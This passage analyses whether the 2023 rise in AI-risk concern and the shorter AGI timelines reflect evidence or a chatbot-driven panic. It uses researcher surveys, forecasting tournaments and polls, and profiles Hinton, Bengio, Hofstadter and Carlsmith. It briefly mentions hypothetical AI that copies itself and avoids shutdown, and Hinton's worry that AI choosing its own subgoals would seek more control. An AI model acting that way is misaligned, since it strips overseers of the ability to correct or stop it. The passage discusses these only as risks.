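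The researchers who answered in summer 2022 could have read about PaLM and Gato, and their survey was still open when Google released Minerva. By then, Metaculus forecasters had already halved their estimates of the time left until human-level AI, but the researchers still predicted 2060. Whatever changed the researchers' forecast came later, in the period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. This timing fits the debunking charge, but it also fits people who hadn't followed language models closely, as many respondents apparently hadn't, and who learned in 2023 what forecasters had learned from technical papers a year earlier.

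A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the shift. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did, so even replacing every other respondent with one of them would move the average by only 11 years. The 2023 respondents from the two original conferences also gave answers much like everyone else's.

The predicted dates are much less reliable than the change in them. In 2023 the forecasts for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job were 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. They suggest that respondents may have been more cautious about jobs because they first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.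 Some may also have considered physical work only when they read "occupations", or imagined employers adopting the machines rather than engineers merely being able to build them. Only the HLMI question, which was about tasks, included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

The 2023 forecast also depended on how the question was asked. People who named a year for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, while people who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Both waits are shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the shift appears whichever version is used. But the longer wait gives a date of about 2057, only about three years earlier than the 2022 forecast of 2060.

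In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers, combining the questions about tasks and occupations and taking the median of respondents' probability curves where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. His even-odds date was 2073, 26 years after the published one for HLMI. He is quite unsure that the median is the better choice, which suggests that the date depends heavily on the analyst's choices. The surveyed researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%.

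So it would be a mistake to rely heavily on the year 2047. But Grace and colleagues analysed all three surveys in the same way, so the difference between the surveys is easier to trust than any single date.

### Does a 13-year shift fit a one-year shift in tasks?

The same researchers moved their dates for individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, only 1.0 year earlier on average. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the 13-year shift in their date for machines being able to do everything.

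Comparing waits makes the difference look smaller. Someone who decides that AI is progressing half again as fast as they had thought should shorten every wait by the same proportion, which takes two years off a six-year wait and about 13 off a 38-year one. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023:

(38 − 24) / 38 ≈ 37%

The wait for full automation fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. For the individual tasks, the 2022 medians that Alexander lists average about six years. Between the surveys, the average task came a little over two years closer, including the fourteen months that had passed, so its wait also fell by roughly a third. The two reductions match less closely than these figures imply, because Alexander's medians come from the version of the question that produces earlier dates. The combined forecasts would have given longer waits for the tasks and a smaller proportional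 cut.

The period before ChatGPT looks odd. On Alexander's figures, the average wait for a task fell from about 11 years in 2016 to about six in 2022, while the wait for HLMI fell only from 45 years to 38. Three tasks whose dates moved by decades account for part of the drop in the task average, but without them it still fell by about a third. If researchers had shortened the HLMI wait by a third in 2022, they would have put HLMI in the early 2050s. They had noticed that particular abilities were arriving sooner but hadn't carried this over to their HLMI forecasts.

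I think the 13-year shift looks more like a late correction than a panic, though the survey can't prove it. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and prove publishable mathematical theorems in 22. An HLMI date 24 years away fits those answers fairly well, but the full-automation date, 93 years away, doesn't fit them at all.

The early end of the forecast moved by fewer years. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two years earlier than in the 2022 survey but two years later than in the 2016 one. If the chatbots had convinced many of them that human-level machines were about to arrive, the change should have been clearest in this date.

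### Cotra, Samotsvety and the superforecasters

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had built an explicit model, so readers can see what changed in her forecast. Her 2020 report estimated when somebody could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She started with the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much more it would take to train a machine of that power. She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much more people would spend, to find when the budget would cover the cost. Her median estimate was 2052.

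In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, she moved it to 2040. Alexander counts four reasons for the change. "One and a half" were that GPT models were more impressive than she had expected, one was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and the other one and a half were corrections to other parts of the model, such as an overestimate of what computing cost in 2020. By his count, less than half of her reasons concerned what AI systems had done, so a 12-year shift in a published timeline can overstate how much its author learned about AI progress.

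On 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT came out, the superforecaster group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. It defined AGI as a system that could pass a hostile Turing test against a person in the top 5% who had experts to consult. These forecasts are close to what Metaculus's strong question had implied the previous autumn, though the definitions differ. The forecasts alone don't show how far the group's views had moved since ChatGPT's release.

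The XPT forecasts are more useful, because the organisers questioned many of the participants again. When forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour hostile Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar also reports forecasts of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%.

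The organisers ran their follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 25%. Both figures were lower than the same group's earlier forecast for 2050, even though AGI must be at least as likely by the later date. This may reflect changes to the survey rather than greater scepticism as ChatGPT appeared. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly as that would. Bostrom might well affirm that AGI exists long before AI meets that definition. The organisers also paid no rewards for accuracy in the follow-up, and participants no longer worked in teams. Some may have answered before ChatGPT was released.

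One question did keep its wording. It asked whether the world economy would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year before 2100.

| Group | Tournament, by 31 October 2022 | Follow-up, November 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI specialists | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

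The superforecasters' estimates barely changed. The experts' estimates fell, but so few experts had answered during the tournament that the drop may only reflect who was in each group. The follow-up answers are also noisy. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of the same burst of growth by 2070, and experts gave 16%. Both figures are higher than their answers for 2100, even though any burst by 2070 would also count as one by 2100. Noise of that size could hide a small increase, but the superforecasters' estimates of explosive growth would have had to rise several-fold to match the Metaculus users' shift, and there is no sign that they did.

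## How far did surveyed estimates of catastrophe rise in 2023?

Surveyed AI researchers gave about the same catastrophe estimates in October 2023 as in summer 2022, even though their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved 13 years closer. For researchers as a group, there may therefore have been almost no rise for the debunking charge to explain. In a small study that began less than three weeks after GPT-4's release, several of the most worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Americans became more worried that AI might threaten human existence, but the best comparison runs from 2015 to January 2023, before GPT-4 came out, and measures worry rather than probability.

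### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in two ways. The older question, from 2016, tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts added a more direct question about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some respondents instead got a narrower version, which asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Grace and colleagues report the answers from both years.

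| Question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |

A median of 5% means that the middle researcher gave a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect a disaster, a misreading that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against. A median can also stay the same while the highest estimates rise sharply, so the mean and the share of researchers giving high estimates are better tests of whether concern grew. On the "extremely bad" question, the mean fell, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, chance would typically move that share by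 only about two points, so it probably doesn't explain the drop. On the extinction questions, one mean rose by half a point and the other fell by about one point.

The mean probability that surveyed AI researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in summer 2022, while the median stayed at 5%. Over the same period, the share who gave such an outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%. The surveys therefore show some researchers becoming more alarmed before ChatGPT was released, but by October 2023 the mean was back at 9%.

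Answers to related questions changed in a similar way. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, according to AI Impacts. Both later surveys also included computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system will give you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want. The share of respondents who called this one of the most important problems in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023.

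Many of the researchers would probably have had some sympathy with the debunking charge, at least when applied to other people. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

The levels in the table are much less reliable than the comparison between years. In 2023 nearly every respondent answered both kinds of question, and they gave extinction a higher average probability (14.4% to 19.4%, depending on the version) than "extremely bad" outcomes (9%), even though extinction is one of those outcomes. The 14.4% comes from a third version, new that year, about the next 100 years. People probably give a smaller number when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider extinction alone.

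The narrower extinction question also got higher answers than the broader one in both years, even though the broader event must be at least as likely. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, or that a specific scenario might feel more likely than the general event that includes it. The gap reappeared in 2023 with several times as many respondents, so noise is now the weaker explanation. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. These differences are all larger than the changes in the two extinction averages from 2022 to 2023. AI Impacts kept its wording the same, so the two years can be compared even if the levels are wrong.

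### Could the surveys have missed a rise?

The weakest part of the comparison is the small number of people who answered the extinction questions in 2022, just 149 for the broader version and 162 for the narrower one. Grace and colleagues publish how widely the answers varied, which is enough to calculate the uncertainty. For the broader question, the standard error of the change in the mean is

√(22.1²/149 + 23²/1321) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

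The mean rose by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval for the true change from a fall of about 3.3 points to a rise of about 4.3.

Many researchers could still have changed their minds. Suppose some jumped from 5% to 20% and the rest didn't change their estimates. Each jump adds 15 points, so a 4.3-point rise in the mean would require about 29% of researchers (4.3/15) to have jumped. The best estimate, a 0.5-point rise, would require only about 3% (0.5/15). The "extremely bad" question had far larger samples, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell, so it is unlikely that close to a quarter of the field jumped this much. A few per cent could easily have done so without noticeably changing the averages.

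Falls in some people's estimates could also have cancelled out rises in others', but large movements in both directions would have had to balance very closely. Answers to the broader extinction question were spread almost exactly as widely in 2023 as in 2022, and their median and mean barely moved. Grace and colleagues could not have seen such movements directly, because they compared two groups of people rather than following the same people over time.

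The survey added four publication venues in 2023, and if authors from those venues were less worried about catastrophe, their answers could also have hidden a rise in the estimates. This is unlikely, because authors from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else.

Non-response could distort the comparison if different kinds of people replied in 2022 and 2023. For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as likely to respond as the average person invited, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the group. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction, against 5% for those from Europe or North America, so a representative sample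 might have been slightly more worried. If the same groups were under-represented in 2022, these biases would largely cancel out.

The survey could have missed a rise only if newly worried researchers had become less willing than others to take it. The opposite seems likelier, since Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods that people who work on AI safety often know about the survey and are keen to take part. Their participation can't explain the 5% median, though, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median for extinction. Respondents also don't seem to have quit in protest at the questions, since 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end.

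However, the surveys could have missed a short panic. AI Impacts asked its questions in October, seven months after GPT-4 came out, so a researcher frightened in March might have calmed down by then.

### Forecasters before and after GPT-4

At the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

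*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides some evidence about the following spring. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Participants estimated the probability that AI would, by 2100, cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

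The study ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, beginning 18 days after GPT-4's release and ending the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and one more raised a figure only to correct a typing mistake. The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so the group did not clearly become more worried.

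Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public were taking the danger more seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public opinion had made governments and companies more likely to slow AI research. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably pass some useful regulation. The public reaction that spring, which critics saw as a panic, can in principle justify a lower estimate, because the probability of a catastrophe depends on how people respond to the danger as well as on what AI systems can do.

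The opening forecasts were made after GPT-4's release, so the study can't show how much the release affected them. The skeptics' earlier forecasts help a little. The organisers had chosen the skeptics for giving extinction less than 1% in 2022, and their median in April 2023 was still only 0.10%, for a slightly broader outcome. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had plainly not persuaded them as a group. At least one of them now gave 3%, which may be a real increase or may reflect the broader definition.

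The skeptics' reasons make this unsurprising. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups which developments by 2030 would change their minds most, and progress in many AI abilities did not rank high. Skeptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger, such as a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A skeptic could therefore be surprised by GPT-4's test scores and still see little reason to raise their estimate of catastrophe.

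The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its results can't be generalized to all forecasters. People picked for extreme views also tend to give less extreme answers when asked again, which may account for some of the fall among the concerned. Both groups spent the two months reading and arguing, the skeptics for a median of 80 hours, so the news was only one possible influence. Although everyone had seen the same chatbots, the final estimates were still more than 160-fold apart, at 20% for the concerned and 0.12% for the skeptics.

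### What polls of the public measured

Monmouth University (2023) asked Americans in April 2015, and again in late January 2023, how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried from 16% to 25%. The later poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, so the size of the rise is rather uncertain.

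Pollsters carried out the second survey two months after ChatGPT's release but before Bing's strange conversations and GPT-4, so it can't show any reaction to the latter two. The surveys were also eight years apart, so they can't show how much of the rise came after ChatGPT and how much had built up gradually since 2015.

The rest of the Monmouth poll shows little sign of a general rise in fear of AI. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and answers about jobs and quality of life barely changed. The share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% to 35%, but people who had followed the news closely were about as worried about AI threatening human existence as people who had heard little or nothing. If publicity about chatbots had caused most of the worry, people who followed the news closely should have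 been clearly more worried. This is only weak evidence against the debunking charge, however, because following the news is different from using a chatbot.

In a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans on 7–11 April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This fits the idea that using AI tools raised concern, but age may explain the difference. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Young people were also more concerned about asteroids and alien invasions, which using ChatGPT would not explain.

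In the whole sample, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov had found the same percentage among more than 20,000 people earlier that month, after asking questions that might have primed them to worry, such as one about pausing AI development. For the later survey, it moved that question and first let people say that such an outcome was impossible. The result didn't change, so the figure is fairly robust to question order. It can't show whether concern rose, because there is no earlier YouGov result to compare it with. It also isn't comparable with Monmouth's 55%, because the two pollsters used different wording and methods. Older people were more worried in Monmouth's poll, but not in YouGov's.

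The 46% can't be converted into a catastrophe estimate either. It is the share of people who feel a certain level of concern, and each of them may have almost any probability in mind. Concern depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much someone thinks about it, as well as on how likely it seems. One of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". That person could truthfully tell a pollster that they were very concerned about AI, and so could someone who thought extinction was more likely than not.

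YouGov's other answers show that people's concern about an outcome can differ from how likely they think it is. About 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about AI alone. These levels of concern can't be read as probabilities, because extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI.

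Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes a comparison over a more useful period, using representative samples of American adults from 2021 and 2023. People had become more confident in what AI can do and more opposed to extending human rights to advanced AI systems. That opposition might have weakened if chatbots had persuaded many people that machines have minds like ours, though people can also refuse rights to something because they fear it. The comparison doesn't show whether people thought extinction was more likely than before.

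### Changed minds or more statements?

Experts can speak publicly about AI risk more often without changing their estimates of it. A researcher who has privately put the risk at 10% for years and first says so in May 2023 adds to the number of alarmed experts in the news, but their estimate hasn't changed. Surveys can help distinguish a change of belief from an increase in public statements, because all respondents are asked the same question, including people who would never sign a letter or talk to a reporter.

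In summer 2022, before ChatGPT, 48% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question about an "extremely bad" outcome, or about 270 people, gave it at least a 10% chance. If the respondents were typical of the 4,271 researchers AI Impacts invited, about 2,000 of those invited would have done the same. About 350 people, not all of them AI researchers, had signed the extinction statement when early reports came out. So there were already enough worried researchers in 2022 to supply that many signatures without anyone changing their mind.

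Grace writes that people often assumed or said that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. When hundreds of experts signed a public statement ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war, readers who had believed this learned that many experts were worried, even if those experts had been worried all along. These readers could reasonably become more worried themselves. But they would be mistaken to assume that all the experts had signed because of GPT-4, and to count the signatures as new evidence about the model's implications.

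The survey results are more consistent with AI researchers speaking out more about catastrophe than with a widespread rise in their estimates of it. A researcher who gave 10% in both 2022 and 2023 made no update for the debunking charge to discredit. ChatGPT may have given that researcher an audience, or made the subject respectable enough to discuss, without changing the estimate.

The same explanation works less well for the public. Monmouth's interviewers phoned people and asked for their views, so the rise from 44% to 55% can't come from worried people volunteering theirs more often. Some may have felt more comfortable admitting to a worry that no longer sounded like science fiction, but many were probably more worried than people had been in 2015.

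A small number of researchers may also have raised their estimates sharply without the surveys showing it. A few dozen would hardly affect the average of a field with many thousands of members, but they could account for much of the news coverage if they were famous. To find out whether a particular signatory changed their mind, we need to know what they thought before 2023.

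## What changed the minds of the researchers who spoke out in 2023?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter each said in 2023 that they had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thought it might take as little as five years. Language models' command of language helped change all three minds. Hinton also relied on an argument about digital hardware that doesn't depend on talking to a model, and Bengio on reasoning abilities that show up in test scores. Of the three, Hofstadter relied most on language. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had expected models to improve quickly and still found the new ones unsettling, which is the clearest first-person evidence for a vividness effect. But he concluded that his earlier calm had been the mistake.

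### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he told the New York Times he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". By that spring he thought five to 20 years was more likely, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. He also told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", and told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

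Hinton changed his mind partly because PaLM, a Google model, could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says that explaining jokes had always been his criterion for whether a chatbot really understood, and that Google's chatbots met it before OpenAI's came out. The 2022 PaLM paper also led Metaculus forecasters to bring their dates forward.

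The debunking charge has some merit here, because Hinton was reacting to a machine's use of language. But his test was whether the machine could explain jokes, and a fluent explanation can still miss the point. The machine was also PaLM, so ChatGPT can't have caused his reaction. However, he described this test after he had changed his mind, which makes it weaker evidence than a test he had published beforehand. A few jokes are also a very small sample compared with a benchmark such as MMLU.

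GPT-4's knowledge also impressed Hinton. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the models behind ChatGPT have at most about a trillion, yet he said that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that such models may have a much better learning algorithm than people do (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). This doesn't obviously follow, because a model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that alone might explain how much it knows. His better argument was that a trained model can pick up a new task quickly. A person could assess both arguments without chatting with GPT-4.

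The argument Hinton has stressed most is that copies of a digital model can share what they learn much faster than people, who have to teach each other in sentences. nbaradar, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, quotes an interview in which he says he came to appreciate this ability while trying to design analog language models at Google, which would use much less power. The same digital network, with the same *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts), can run on thousands of machines at once. Each machine can train on different data and send the resulting weight changes to the others. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said in a talk described by Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

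Hinton's argument that copies of a network can pool what they learn doesn't depend on machines being able to hold a conversation. Engineers had been training copies in parallel for years, but Hinton had only recently appreciated what this meant. It also tells us little about when machines will overtake people, because a thousand copies of a poor learner may still not know much after pooling their knowledge. The pooling becomes alarming only when a single copy is already a good learner.

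Hinton seems to agree, at least in some accounts. In October 2023, he attributed his alarm to the rapid advances in ChatGPT and PaLM and to the advantages of being digital, according to *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event* (Sorensen, 2023). In an interview with Steven Bartlett that The Singju Post transcribed, he said ChatGPT had changed the general population's view, but his own changed when he realised how much better digital intelligence was at sharing. The two accounts are compatible, but the second alone would suggest that chatbots had played no part in his change of mind.

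Hinton's reasons for expecting danger also bear on Yann LeCun's claim that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, because they don't assume that machines share the human appetite for dominance. Brown reports Hinton saying that people have built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, and that AI doesn't. Hinton worries that somebody will let AI systems choose their own subgoals, and that the systems will find that "getting more control" helps with almost any goal. He does attribute minds to chatbots, and told the Convocation Hall audience that they may have subjective experience, but his worry about subgoals doesn't depend on this.

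### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio has written more about his own psychology than Hinton has. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that a machine whose aims differ from ours could be dangerous. He set the argument aside because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", society would benefit from weaker systems long before then, and nobody could design safety measures for machines whose workings were still unknown. These reasons all depended on human-level AI being far off, so a much earlier arrival date was bound to weaken them.

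When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two he grew more impressed, and decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test. He calls this "completely unexpected, for me and many others". He also noticed that ChatGPT could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning".

GPT-4 counted against a position Bengio had published. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning, which he calls *system 2*. GPT-4 was visibly better at this kind of reasoning, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the computing power and the training. Bengio had also been working for more than two years on a method that might supply the missing ability, so he had two reasons to think neural networks were getting closer to it. His new estimate was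 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

His judgement that ChatGPT had mastered language is the most vulnerable to the debunking charge, because it came from using the chatbot. Most of his other reasons don't have this weakness. He pointed out that people can cheaply retrain or instruct a harmless model to do harm, and that a program called AutoGPT had shown how to turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

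He also adopted Hinton's argument about copying, and added that speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, someone would need

(175 × 10⁹ × 16) / 39 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 2,300 years, to read them all aloud. Bengio credits the argument to a talk Hinton gave in May 2023. He had signed the letter calling for a pause in March, so that talk can't have been a reason for signing. He told WNYC Studios that the motive for the letter was the "unexpected and rapid rise" in what ChatGPT and then GPT-4 could do.

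Time reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Critics could fairly quote this as evidence of fright, but by his own account his concern grew over several months while he read and thought, whereas a simple fright should be strongest at first.

Bengio believes that his feelings mostly pushed him away from worrying about AI. He had built his career and identity on the idea that his work did good, and it was painful to think it might do great harm, so he had been "looking the other way". In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". A belief that hurts the person who holds it is less likely to be wishful thinking, but it can still be biased, and he says that his probably is to some degree. He also writes about his fear for a grandchild who was 20 months old,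 which is a good reason to care more about a catastrophe but doesn't make one more likely.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter is the clearest case of someone whose mind changed because of what chatbots wrote, even though he knew better than almost anyone that people read too much into a computer's words. He wrote the 1995 definition of this tendency, known as the ELIZA effect.

Hofstadter's reasons go back to the mid-1960s, when he wrote a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 interview with Kim, he said the program made him ask why his own sentences meant something and the computer's didn't. He answered that words have meaning when they track things in the world. If a system's words match the world coherently and consistently for long enough, he thinks we have to grant that they mean something. He describes "a kind of a slippery slope"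 from meaning to ideas, then to thinking, and then to "some degree of consciousness".

Douglas Hofstadter had long been sceptical of AI. In a 2018 essay, he wrote that Google's translation program "doesn't even know that words stand for things" (quoted in David Brooks (2023), *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*). In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (June 2022), he described nonsense questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered that they typically eat toast and fruit. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless" and complained that most people never probe these systems sceptically. He wrote that machine consciousness was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to this.

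A year later he told Kim that he used to think it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come near a human mind. Now part of him expected AI to eclipse humanity in five years, part of him expected it in 20, and part of him had no idea. He knew the chatbots still made mistakes, and had seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. But such nonsense was becoming rarer, and he thought most of what the systems wrote was coherent and sensible.

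His response was consistent with his own theory, which treated coherent language as the right evidence. ELIZA couldn't have passed his test, because it mostly repeated users' statements back to them. This doesn't establish that the test is a good one. Users found that GPT-3 could reject absurd questions if its instructions told it to, so the 2022 experiment probably made the model look worse than it was, and part of his later surprise came from having underestimated it. He also didn't tell Kim that he had tried the nonsense questions on GPT-4, which would have been the obvious comparison.

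One of his reasons concerned how the models are built, not how they converse. Signals pass through these models in only one direction, and he had thought deep thinking would need loops. The contrast is less sharp than he suggested, since each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, which is a loop of sorts.

His fear was also much older than ChatGPT. He told Kim that his doubts had begun about 20 years earlier, and mentioned Deep Blue's chess victory and later Go programs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, heard him tell a room of Google engineers in May 2014 that he was "terrified". A program that composed in the style of Chopin had especially upset him, because many of the music teachers who heard one of its pieces beside a real one had mistaken it for the real Chopin. He feared then that human creativity might be easy to mechanise. Mitchell, who knew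 his arguments well, didn't share his alarm.

He still expressed much of that fear in 2023. He told Kim that he felt "diminished", and that AI would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. Much of this distress would remain even if the machines were harmless. He said it wasn't clear whether AI would destroy humanity, only that it was "certainly conceivable". He gave no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, although he is often counted among the people who raised theirs that year.

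Hofstadter raised a different concern in a summer 2023 essay, calling the models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery (quoted in Mill, 2023, *Hofstadter on LLMs*). He also warned that treating them as reliable authorities is "a deep mistake" (quoted in The Decoder, 2023). He later wrote to a reader who believed a chatbot had become conscious, warning of "the power of the Eliza effect on intelligent humans". In the letter, which appears in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he says that such text seems emptier to him the more of it he reads. He doesn't explain how this fits with the slippery slope he described to Kim.

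### Joe Carlsmith

Carlsmith's case is almost the reverse of Hofstadter's. He had followed AI closely, knew about scaling laws and expected language models to improve fast. In his essay of May 2023, he wrote that, at the level of his explicit beliefs, he was not very surprised by the newest models, and shouldn't have been. But when he first used one, thoughts like "real deal" and "fire alarm" came from his "gut", his term for his instinctive sense of what is real.

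Carlsmith gives an even clearer example. In April 2023 researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters in a simulated town who spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith read the beginning, looked at the picture, and felt that he himself was more likely to be living in a simulation. Yet a friend had predicted this sort of program months earlier, and he hadn't doubted it. If he had given it a 95% chance, say, seeing it could have raised the probability of any other belief by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the strength of his feeling came from the picture.

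This is what critics say happened to everyone in 2023, and the debunking charge implies that Carlsmith should return to his earlier, calmer view. He thinks that view was wrong. He compares it to the calm of young men who go cheerfully off to war. If asked, they might have said that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die, but they hadn't really taken it in. Similarly, everyone knows they will die, yet a terminal patient who sees their scans still seems to learn something. The shock in these cases shows that the person had been failing to use what they knew.

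He thinks this had distorted his own numbers. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply that, if such AI were built, the chance of catastrophe would be

5% / 65% ≈ 7.7%

When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than his estimate implied. Soon after the 2021 report, he raised his overall estimate from 5% to above 10%. With his 65% chance that such machines will be built unchanged, the new estimate implies a risk above about 15% once they exist. The timing means the release of ChatGPT can't easily explain the change.

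Fear felt up close may still be mistaken, as in Carlsmith's example of someone with a phobia of flying who boards a plane. He calls it a judgement call whether to trust the view from a distance or the view up close, but for AI he sides with his future self, who will have "a lot more data". He adds that if he meets very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should trust that reaction too.

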